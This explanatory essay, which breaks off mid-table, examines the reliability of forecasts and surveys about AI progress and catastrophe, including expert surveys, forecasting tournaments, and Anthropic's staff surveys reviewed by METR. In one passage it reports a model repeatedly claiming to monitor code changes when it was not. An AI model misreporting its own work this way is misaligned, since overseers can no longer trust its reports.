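In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days, or 49 days if everything went as badly as possible. They took 55 days on average, and only about 30 percent finished by the date they had predicted. In other experiments in the paper, people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's. For their own forecasts, they relied on a plan for the task ahead and gave little weight to how earlier tasks had gone.

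Kahneman had seen the same thing in a team he led to write a school textbook on decision-making. He asked each member to write down separately how long the book would take, and all the answers were between 18 and 30 months. Then he asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Yet his own written forecast had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

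Everyone on that team answered honestly, but writing the answers down separately did not help because the members shared the same bias. The expert already had the information the team needed, but used it only when Kahneman asked about other teams.

The usual remedy is therefore to start from the record of similar projects. The British Treasury, for example, tells officials to raise early cost estimates based on how far past projects of the same type overran, by up to 66 percent for unusual civil engineering works. An organisation doing something new may have no comparable projects to start from.

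## How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

People who forecast AI have few comparable technologies to start from and no past cases of human extinction. But they have forecast test scores, competition results and dates that have now passed, and anyone can check those forecasts against what happened.

### Test scores and medals

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists, mostly in AI, biological, nuclear or climate risks. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. Most questions were about disasters by 2100, but some were about AI tests, and in 2025 the institute compared those forecasts with the results.

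Both groups had thought the actual results unlikely, the superforecasters especially.

| Result by mid-2025 | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
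| Average | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035 and the specialists' was 2030. AI systems managed it in July 2025.

Each of the four results favours the specialists by between 2 and 4 to 1. Together they would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but all four followed from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Across all the short-run questions, including those on other subjects, the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between specialists and superforecasters. Both groups were also too optimistic about carbon removal and cheap hydrogen, so general doubt about new technology doesn't explain their low forecasts for AI.

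Paid forecasters had made a similar mistake a year earlier. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI test scores for June 2022. On MATH, where the best system then scored 6.9 percent, the forecasters predicted 12.7 percent and the result was 50.3 percent. On MMLU they predicted 57.1 percent and the result was 67.5 percent. But they overestimated progress on a test of whether image classifiers withstand deliberately altered pictures, predicting 70.4 percent when the result was 66.6 percent.

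### Forecasts that ran too fast

Some well-known forecasters expected AI to advance much faster than it did. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. In 2021 hospitals were still short of radiologists. But people remember such predictions because they failed, so we can't use them to judge how often forecasters expect too much.

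*AI 2027* is more useful for this purpose because it contained dated numbers. In April 2025, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published this scenario of very fast AI progress. It predicted that the best AI system would solve 85 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by mid-2025, but the best published score by then was about 75 percent. The group later estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was roughly two-thirds as fast as in the scenario.

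Most of the large misses on test scores were underestimates of progress, while the dates that were too early often came from people who expected a success in the laboratory to change a whole occupation soon afterwards. A reader therefore can't correct forecasts about AI by shifting every date in the same direction. None of these tests measured harm, so even predicting every score correctly would not show that a forecaster can predict a catastrophe.

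### The standing panel

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The public expected less progress than the experts did in 71 percent of the forecasts, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expects 10 percent. Nobody can score the 2030 forecasts yet, but if progress keeps exceeding the experts' expectations, the public's forecasts will prove less accurate than the experts'.

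One of the panel's questions nearly resolved straight away. In the survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25 percent chance by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the developer Anthropic. This did not count because the company had already released the models (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026), so forecasters who had correctly expected governments to step in soon got no credit for it.

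Other forecasts from the same survey will take longer to grade than their dates suggest. In 2025, Americans told the FBI they had lost nearly $21 billion to cybercrime. For 2026, the median expert forecast $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI will publish the 2026 figure long before 2030, but the scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, so nobody will know until then which forecast to compare it with.

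### Four rounds of the same survey

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its main question about timing is when machines will reach "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which they can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks when machines could fully automate every occupation. Each date below is the one by which respondents, taken together, gave a 50 percent chance of the milestone being reached.

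| Round | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In eight years, the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18.

Three revisions in the same direction look like the slow adjustment of the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts in 2021 and 2022. But three revisions are few, and the largest came between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, when ChatGPT's release gave everyone real new information. The respondents also changed, because AI Impacts drew the first two rounds from authors at two conferences (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022) and the later ones from six conferences and journals. But it kept the questions nearly identical, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in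 AI* (2023).

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find the same shift towards earlier dates in prediction markets and in models based on computing power. Their RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, was largely drafted by language models and checked by human researchers. They argue that agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. But the people using these methods have watched the same AI systems improve and have read each other's forecasts, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were unrelated. The review also lists the lack of resolved forecasts against which to check calibration among the field's main weaknesses.

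### All tasks or all occupations

The gap between the two columns is larger than any change between rounds. It was 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in December 2024.

The gap is also in the wrong direction, because the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. AI Impacts put the two questions to different respondents, so no individual had to notice the contradiction. Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps "every occupation" makes people think of nurses and priests, while "every task" makes them think of tests that computers already pass.

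The wording of the question also affects the dates people give. AI Impacts asks some respondents how likely the event is within 10, 20 and 50 years, and asks others how many years it will take to become 10, 50 and 90 percent likely. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts the forecast by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition of the event is the same.

Researchers then have to turn the answers into a single curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that they fit a continuous distribution to each person's three answers and then combine the distributions. Both steps require judgment. Suppose a respondent gives a 15 percent chance within 20 years and a 35 percent chance within 50, but doesn't say when the chance reaches 50 percent. A straight line through those two points reaches 50 percent after about 72 years, while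 a lognormal curve, which flattens out as time passes, reaches it after 86.

Combining the curves can produce a date that hardly anyone holds. If 40 of 100 researchers think an event 95 percent likely by 2047 and the other 60 think it 20 percent likely, the average is

0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 20 = 50 percent.

The headline would then be that researchers expect the event by 2047, although most of them think it unlikely by then. Anyone who quotes a single year from these surveys should at least state which question it came from.

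### The survey of December 2024

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' main report on the latest survey round, appeared in September 2026, more than 18 months after the answers came in. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers who had published in 2023 and received 2,052 replies. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

On average, respondents gave an 18.3 percent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The mean rose slightly from 16.2 percent in 2023, while the median doubled from 5 to 10 percent.

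The doubling is less dramatic than it sounds, because a few respondents choosing a different round number can move this median between 5 and 10 percent. Across the three versions of the question that AI Impacts asked, only 51 percent of respondents gave an answer of at least 10 percent. The upper part of the distribution is less sensitive to a few answers. About a quarter of respondents gave at least 25 percent, and their answers account for most of the mean.

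These respondents also disagreed about how fast AI should develop. When asked which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster pace than the current one, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one.

### Which estimates can be compared

Several other groups have given estimates that newspapers quote side by side with these.

| Who answered, and when | How they came to answer | Event | By when | Result |
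|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | About 15% of those invited | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, caused by AI | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | About 10% of those invited | The same | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 people at a meeting on existential risk who agreed to publication | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
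| AI specialists in the tournament, 2022 | Recruited for several months | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years, because of AI | 2100 | Median 12% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | The same | The same | 2100 | Median 2.1% |
| Experts on the standing panel, May–June 2026 | Repeatedly surveyed panel | The same | 2100 | Median 2% if progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Delphi panel, late 2025 | 272 experts over three rounds | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm | Late 2030 | Mean 21.5% for the risk with the most severe expected harm |

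The two surveys of AI researchers can be compared, since the wording and the publications are the same, and the tournament's two groups can be compared too. The panel's experts forecast nearly the same event as the tournament's, but their forecasts were conditional. If their unconditional forecast fell between their slow and rapid figures, it would be somewhat lower than that of the AI specialists in 2022. Other pairs of rows differ in at least two of population, event and deadline, so a reader can't tell which of these caused a difference in their results.

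Results can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey before the event began. These people had chosen to attend a talk on the subject. The safety leaders asked in February 2026 had made it their career, which people who think the risk negligible seldom do, so their median of 25 percent is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. Several of them also remarked that permanent disempowerment need not be a disaster, so even within this small group people were estimating different events.

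In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method to assess 24 kinds of AI risk. Assuming organisations carry on as they do now, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. They gave the highest chance, 21.5 percent, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. Assuming practical safeguards, they still gave five risks more than a 10 percent chance.

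These numbers look hard to reconcile with the standing panel's. The panel's median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25 percent chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Together, these imply a chance of roughly 15 percent by 2031. The Delphi experts' forecasts imply at least a 21.5 percent chance of one or more catastrophes by late 2030, even though their threshold for deaths is 20,000 times higher.

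Different definitions probably explain much of this. The Delphi scale also counts intangible harm, such as the collapse of democratic norms, which no one can express in deaths or dollars. Saeri and colleagues warn that the scale's levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and that the percentages summarise the panel's beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The Delphi figures are therefore better for ranking risks than for setting an insurance premium.

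The institute reports that rapid progress raises the risk of a global AI catastrophe about fivefold. That fits the standing panel's forecasts for 2050 (5 percent with rapid progress, 1 percent with slower progress) and 2100 (10 percent and 2 percent), but for 2030 the risk is more than twelve times as high (1 percent and 0.08 percent). As with the mask mandates, comparing two conditional forecasts doesn't measure how much slowing AI down would reduce the risk.

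In autumn 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new, smaller survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is probably a survey by the news site Cybernews, which questioned 103 authors of AI papers online between 1 and 9 October, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). In that survey, 30 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent found it somewhat plausible. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Respondents may also have meant different probabilities by "very plausible", with one meaning 5 percent and another 60.

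### Do researchers have special knowledge of the future?

Knowing how to build a system is different from knowing how it will affect the world. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object that AI Impacts treats its respondents as if they had relevant knowledge that others lack. They argue that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided researchers are, and that asking about extinction excludes other concerns. They also cite work in the sociology of technology that predicts the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than those one step removed.

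In their own survey in the summer of 2024, they instead asked researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 percent.

This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry most about fraud, which she sees every week. The open-ended question measures what comes to mind first, so a reader can't turn the 3 percent into an estimate of how likely researchers think a disaster is.

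The other common objection is that the people who reply may not be representative. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), which summarizes the 2023 round, one reader argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts responds to this kind of criticism in its *FAQ*, saying that people underestimate how robust the method is because they misunderstand it, perhaps as a result of the group's overly brief descriptions. The survey team checked for such a bias in the 2023 round and found that most groups they could distinguish had replied at similar rates.

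That check is reassuring about traits the researchers could observe in advance, but it can't detect a difference in opinion between people who replied and people who didn't, because nobody knows what the second group thinks. If a tenth of those invited reply and 51 percent of them give at least a 10 percent chance, the share among everyone invited could be anything from 5 to 95 percent, though it is unlikely to be near either end. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues has the same problem, with a response rate of 7.6 percent.

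O'Donovan and colleagues make the stronger case on accuracy. No evidence shows that publishing at an AI conference helps a person estimate the chance of extinction, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts itself advises caution because even experts may be inaccurate about an unprecedented event. The criticism that probabilities hide disagreement is much weaker. About half of the respondents gave a probability below 10 percent, and a quarter gave 25 percent or more. Readers learn more about the disagreement from this published distribution than they would from a list of the respondents' main worries.

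The surveys' modest but useful finding for policy is that many people who know the technology do not regard the risk as negligible. The December 2024 round probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts gets its addresses.

### What long discussion changed

AI specialists and superforecasters in the tournament mostly failed to converge, even after months of exchanging arguments, with prizes for good ones. The specialists' median probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. If the groups had disagreed only because each lacked the other's information, the discussion should have brought them together. Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament's figure as roughly 3 percent, which is the specialists' median and leaves out the superforecasters'.

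Perhaps the participants had too many questions to discuss any of them deeply. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a second study on AI alone, with 11 people who were worried about the risk and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, talking to experts and debating. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent.

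The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Their own forecasts implied that learning the answer to the best question they found would, on average, close only about 5 percent of the gap between the sceptics and the worried group. The two groups disagreed less about the next thousand years, over which the sceptics gave a broader set of terrible outcomes a 30 percent chance and the worried group gave it 40 percent. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how quickly AI could become that dangerous and how much time people would have to respond.

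Getting a single forecast from these 22 people still requires choosing how to combine their answers, and that choice affects the result far more than the eight weeks of discussion did. The mean of the two final medians is about 10 percent, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7 percent.

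## What have AI developers' staff been asked, and what did they answer?

Surveys of conference authors reach few people at the leading AI companies, but a company can survey its own staff. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has done so several times and used the answers to judge how dangerous a new model is. In its best-known surveys, Anthropic asked staff whether the model could do a junior colleague's job, not how likely a catastrophe was.

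### Why Anthropic asked

Anthropic fears that AI systems able to do AI research could speed up progress until its safety checks can't keep up. Its safety policy therefore set a threshold for models that can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model crossed it, the company would have to describe the main risks from a model that pursues the wrong goals and show that it had reduced them to an acceptable level.

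Automated tests can rule this out only while models fail them, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, passed most of them. In one test, with experimental supporting software, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic had estimated that an expert would need 40 hours to make the code 300 times faster. In the system card, which describes its tests of the model, Anthropic writes that its decision therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

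Anthropic's survey for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, was more demanding in some ways. It recruited 18 people, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of its coding tool, and had them spend over two hours testing the model on their own work. It decided in advance to rule out the threshold if fewer than half of them said the model could completely automate a junior researcher and their median estimated productivity gain was below threefold. None of the 18 thought the model had crossed the threshold, though two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats. The median estimated gain was twofold.

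When it asked staff about Opus 4.6, Anthropic included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles, because the heaviest users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. But people who use a model less also know less about what it can do. This time the company set no limit in advance, so nobody can say which result would have changed the decision. It said only that it would expect a model over the threshold to get many "yes" answers across most or all of its fields of work.

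### Sixteen answers

Respondents were asked whether better supporting software and tools could, within three months, turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher in their field.

| Answer | First count | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (under 50 percent) | 11 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

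Anthropic contacted all five people who had not answered "unlikely". Several of them had given other answers that did not fit well with their answer to this question, for example that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic said the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The system card then gives the result as 0 of 16, but it also reports that some respondents thought Opus 4.6 would already qualify with sufficiently powerful supporting software.

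Checking surprising answers is sensible, but checking only the answers on one side distorts the count. Suppose 5 of 20 people think replacement is likely, and one in five people in each camp ticks the wrong box. There are then 7 "yes" answers, 4 from people who meant yes and 3 from people who meant no. If the company talks only to those 7, it corrects the 3 mistakes but misses the person who meant yes and ticked no, so it reports 4 instead of 5.

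In this example the follow-up still helped, because 4 is closer to the truth than 7. But a one-sided follow-up can only lower the number. If two of the remaining four also change their answers because they sense what their employer would prefer, the company reports 2.

Anthropic published both the first count and the final one, and called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also wrote the risk analysis that would have been required if the model had crossed the threshold. The survey mattered more in the company's Risk Report of February 2026, where it was a main input to the conclusion that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research.

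### What "unlikely" leaves open

In May 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a review of that part of the Risk Report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the survey provides little evidence about the overall level of risk.

The most serious problem with the questionnaire is its answer options. The lowest, "unlikely", covered anything under 50 percent. Someone who saw a 1 percent chance that the model could soon replace a junior researcher had to give the same answer as someone who saw a 49 percent chance. Manski found the same loss of information in yes-or-no questions about buying a car. Even if all 16 people had answered "unlikely" and were perfectly calibrated, the probability could have been anywhere between 0 and 50 percent. A company that wants to call a risk very low needs to know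 whether its staff put the probability near 0 or near 50 percent.

An answer of "unlikely" also can't be scored, because it could mean 1 percent or 49 percent. If it was clear after the three months that nobody could have turned the model into a replacement, a forecast of 1 percent would have a squared error of 0.0001 and a forecast of 49 percent would have one of 0.24. Whatever happened, Anthropic could not have learned which of the "unlikely" answers came from its better forecasters.

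The questionnaire's wording also hinted at an expected result. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is Anthropic's name for a stricter level of safeguards, and staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thinks this wording could have led people to understate what the model can do, but considers the issue minor. Measuring the effect would require a second version of the survey with neutral wording.

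METR also calls the follow-up conversations a minor issue. It has no reason to think that Anthropic strongly pressured anyone, though it saw only summaries of what they said.

Sixteen people are also very few. If they had been a random sample and all had answered "unlikely", up to 17 percent of the technical staff could still have disagreed, since a random sample of 16 would miss a group that size about 5 percent of the time (0.83¹⁶). The first count of 5 in 16 would fit a true share anywhere from about 11 to 59 percent. But more respondents would not have solved the main problem, because a thousand people choosing among the same answers would have left the same range of 50 percentage points.

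### From a junior researcher to a catastrophe

Even a better survey would not have been enough to support the Risk Report's conclusion. METR objects that AI could greatly speed up AI progress without completely replacing researchers. If AI systems did all the programming, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, while people only chose the direction, progress could become fast enough to cause the harms that Anthropic fears. Staff could still truthfully answer "unlikely" in that situation.

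Anthropic's conclusion also covered research in every field, including those relevant to weapons, but the survey asked only about AI research. The company assumes that AI systems will automate AI research before other dangerous fields, so the automation of AI research can serve as an early warning. METR thinks this is probably right but wants an argument for it, such as a comparison of how AI systems and human experts perform in several sciences.

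METR also doubts that staff are calibrated at all about such questions, based on its own trials comparing AI's measured effects on software developers' work with the effects the developers perceived. It especially doubts that people who have spent little time with a model can judge the most it could do with better tools.

METR agreed with the Risk Report's conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research. Anthropic also privately gave METR examples of the model's mistakes and other data. These lowered METR's estimate of the risk, but not enough on their own to make METR agree.

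So the staff's final answers may well have been right. But Anthropic had to decide before the model's release, and much of the evidence that persuaded METR appeared only afterward.

### Two versions of the review

METR published two reviews of the Risk Report. The original covers the report as METR first received it, and the updated one allows for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. The original contains two more objections. METR considered it a significant issue that Anthropic had counted as a "no" the person who never answered directly. METR wrote that an accurate summary would be that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent after follow-up and one did not directly answer.

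The other objection was that the Risk Report left out the word "modest". The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the supporting software, so the omission made the result sound slightly stronger than it was, as if staff had said that even large improvements would not be enough.

Both versions reach the same overall verdict. METR recommends reading the original, and anyone who reads the updated review should at least read its appendix, because the main text contains no objection to how Anthropic presented its evidence. Only the appendix explains that the claim about all 16 participants was inaccurate.

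Anthropic's nondisclosure agreement with METR let the company remove sensitive information and gave it a general right to veto publication of either version. Anthropic removed nothing and let METR publish. It had also allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed a veto.

Reviewers may soften a draft to get it published even if the company never uses its veto, and Anthropic saw a list of METR's objections in March and a draft in April. The final text is sharply critical, which suggests that METR did not soften it much. If a review written under such terms were favourable, readers would have much less evidence about whether it had been softened. METR wants companies to be able to remove sensitive information but nothing else. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies in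 a separate pilot had no right to approve its industry-wide report.

### What happened to the survey

Anthropic asked a similar question about Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that it made available only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in April, reports that 1 of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Another 4 gave it a 50 percent chance of being able to do so after three months of work on the supporting software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation with participants, as the numbers for Opus 4.6 had, but it didn't hold one.

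The final results rose from 0 of 16 for Opus 4.6 to 5 of 18, but the Opus 4.6 result was 5 of 16 before the follow-up. Compared with that earlier result, the share barely changed, from 31 to 28 percent, although the model had improved a great deal.

This odd result has several possible explanations. The company questioned different people, and this time it counted answers of exactly 50 percent. Staff may also expect more of a "replacement" as they get used to better tools. Or the true share may have risen, and the samples may have been too small to show it.

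By then the survey mattered less, because a new version of Anthropic's policy had set a much higher threshold. A model now has to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress through automated research, for example by doubling its pace. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, talked to employees, watched their work and decided that Mythos Preview met neither condition. The main reason was that staff used the model every day and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones.

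Anthropic admits that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for such a judgment. Staff opinion still informs the decision, but through one person's impression of it. A count of 18 answers is weak evidence, but outsiders can see it and argue about it, as METR did.

Anthropic ran no new survey for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8. It reasoned that the model was less capable than Mythos Preview, so the earlier conclusion still held. Instead, it published examples of the model's mistakes, chosen from problems that staff had flagged in about 5,600 sessions. In one example, the model repeatedly claimed to be monitoring code changes when it wasn't.

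Examples like this show that a model is unreliable in ways a good researcher is not, but not how often it fails or how much research it speeds up despite its failures. The company also picked these examples to support its conclusion.

Anthropic published another Risk Report in August 2026. The commentator Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

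### Four times more productive

Anthropic's staff also estimate how much more productive AI makes them. For Opus 4.6, their estimates ranged from 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent, or twice the output. For Mythos Preview, the company reported a roughly fourfold gain. That is above the threefold limit it had set for the median answer about Opus 4.5, but it had dropped the limit by then and may have asked a different question.

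*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, objects to taking the 4x figure literally. Read literally, the figure means that Anthropic would be just as well off if it lost all its AI tools but every technical employee could do four hours' work in each hour, in meetings and planning as well as in programming. The post's author thinks this very unlikely. His own low-confidence guess is about 1.55, and he believes that well-informed Anthropic employees would name a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

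If he believed the gain was fourfold, he would expect AI to take over a developer's coding in about 1.3 years instead of four.

To see what a gain in staff productivity does to the pace of AI progress, Redwood Research uses a simple formula. Research needs both labour and computing power for experiments, and faster staff don't get more computers. If labour becomes X times as productive, research therefore speeds up by only X^0.55. Research accounts for roughly two-thirds of AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs, which continue as before:

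pace of progress = ⅔ × X^0.55 + ⅓.

For X = 4, the formula gives about 1.75. Anthropic's policy treats a doubling as dramatic acceleration, which would require an X of about 5.3.

The exponent 0.55 is itself a guess, and Redwood Research considers values of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. The formula then gives these results:

| Exponent | Pace if staff are 1.55 times as productive | Pace if staff are 4 times as productive |
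|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| 0.55 | 1.18 | 1.76 |
| 0.7 | 1.24 | 2.09 |

A gain of 1.55 would put progress well below double the normal pace whichever exponent one chooses, but a literal fourfold gain could mean that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold of a doubling. Anthropic instead estimated from the same fourfold figure that a doubling would require a gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research finds that estimate very hard to believe if the fourfold figure is taken literally.

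It probably means something else. Suppose an engineer spends half her week programming and AI makes her four times as fast at it. Her programming then takes an eighth of a week and everything else still takes half, so she finishes her old workload in 0.625 of a week and is 1.6 times as productive overall. She could honestly answer "four times" if she was thinking of programming, or "1.6 times" if she was thinking of her whole job.

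Even that overstates the benefit if she spends the saved time on less important things. Anthropic studied how its staff use Claude, in research that included a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, and found that 8.6 percent of the tasks in its coding tool were small fixes of a kind people would usually have put off. Such fixes are worth something, but less than the time they would have taken by hand.

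METR's *AI usage survey* (2026) asked about the value of people's work as well as its speed. METR thinks that answers about speed tend to overstate value, but that value is harder for people to think about. METR compared several measures for consistency but had little way to test whether people's perceptions matched reality. The respondents were a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach.

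Redwood Research would rather hear from employees who have thought carefully about the different meanings of "productivity" than from a random sample of staff. That makes sense if most of the spread from 30 to 700 percent comes from people answering different questions, because a larger sample would then only give a more precise average of answers that measure different things.

### Estimates of catastrophe

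Staff's answers about replacing a junior researcher are weak evidence of how likely they think a disaster is. In 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, made an early attempt to ask about that directly. He wrote to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, some of them at AI developers, and 44 replied.

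Bensinger asked how likely the future was to turn out drastically worse than it could have been. The median answers were 20 percent for this happening because humanity did too little technical safety research, and 30 percent for it happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Both events are broader than human extinction, since the future can fall far short of its potential even if humanity survives.

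At least 22 of the 44 people who replied answered 20 percent or more to the question about safety research. Because another 73 didn't reply, the share of all 117 who would have given such an answer could be anything from 19 to 81 percent. Bensinger had also approached people who had chosen to work on the risk, so even a full set of replies would not have shown what a typical engineer at an AI company believed. The survey also took place before ChatGPT existed, when these companies were much smaller, so we can't use it to infer what their staff think now.

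None of these surveys combined a question about catastrophe with a representative sample of staff at several AI developers. Anthropic's covered one company and a different question, and METR's sampled people who were easy to reach. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders who want to raise concerns, also has a staff survey, but people who know and trust such a group are probably more worried than their colleagues. Any headline about what "AI lab employees" believe is therefore worth checking against who answered the survey.

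### Letters, resignations and interviews

In 2026, current and former staff of AI developers also spoke out without being surveyed. Some signed an open letter, some resigned publicly, and some gave filmed interviews about the dangers of AI. Because these people volunteered, their number depends on how many staff hold a view and how many of those are willing to state it publicly.

If 50 of a company's 5,000 employees have spoken out, they may be the only ones who are worried, or 2,500 may be worried and only one in fifty of them has spoken out. We can conclude from the count only that at least 1 percent of the staff are worried. If 100 speak out the following year, the number of worried employees may have doubled, or a few well-known resignations may have made it easier to speak.

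Volunteers also tend to hold stronger views than colleagues who broadly agree with them. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent has far more reason to give up a well-paid job over it than someone who puts it at 5 percent. The average probability given in interviews is therefore probably higher than the average among all staff. Film-makers add to this bias when they choose the guests with the most striking things to say.

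Employees can have many reasons for silence besides feeling safe, though, so the silence of everyone else doesn't show that they are confident. Public praise from executives and staff doesn't balance the warnings either, because those people also chose to speak.

Individual statements can still be valuable as testimony. When the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in 1985 that the space shuttle's seals could fail, his managers could check his claim without surveying his colleagues. Similarly, if a former employee reports that a company skipped a particular safety test, investigators can ask for the records. If she says that AI has a 30 percent chance of killing everyone, she has given one person's forecast. Her resignation shows that she believes it, but doesn't show that her forecasts are well calibrated.

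## Do the conditions for a reliable aggregate hold among AI developers' staff?

A resignation letter gives one employee's forecast, but a survey of the whole company could collect thousands. Whether their average would be reliable depends on six conditions, all of which mattered for forecasts on other subjects.

| Condition | Example of why it matters |
|---|---|
| Relevant knowledge | Workers' answers helped predict who would lose a job, but investors were most hopeful before poor stock returns |
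| Errors that do not all run one way | The Blue Chip economists mostly missed bond rates in the same direction, and averaging did not help |
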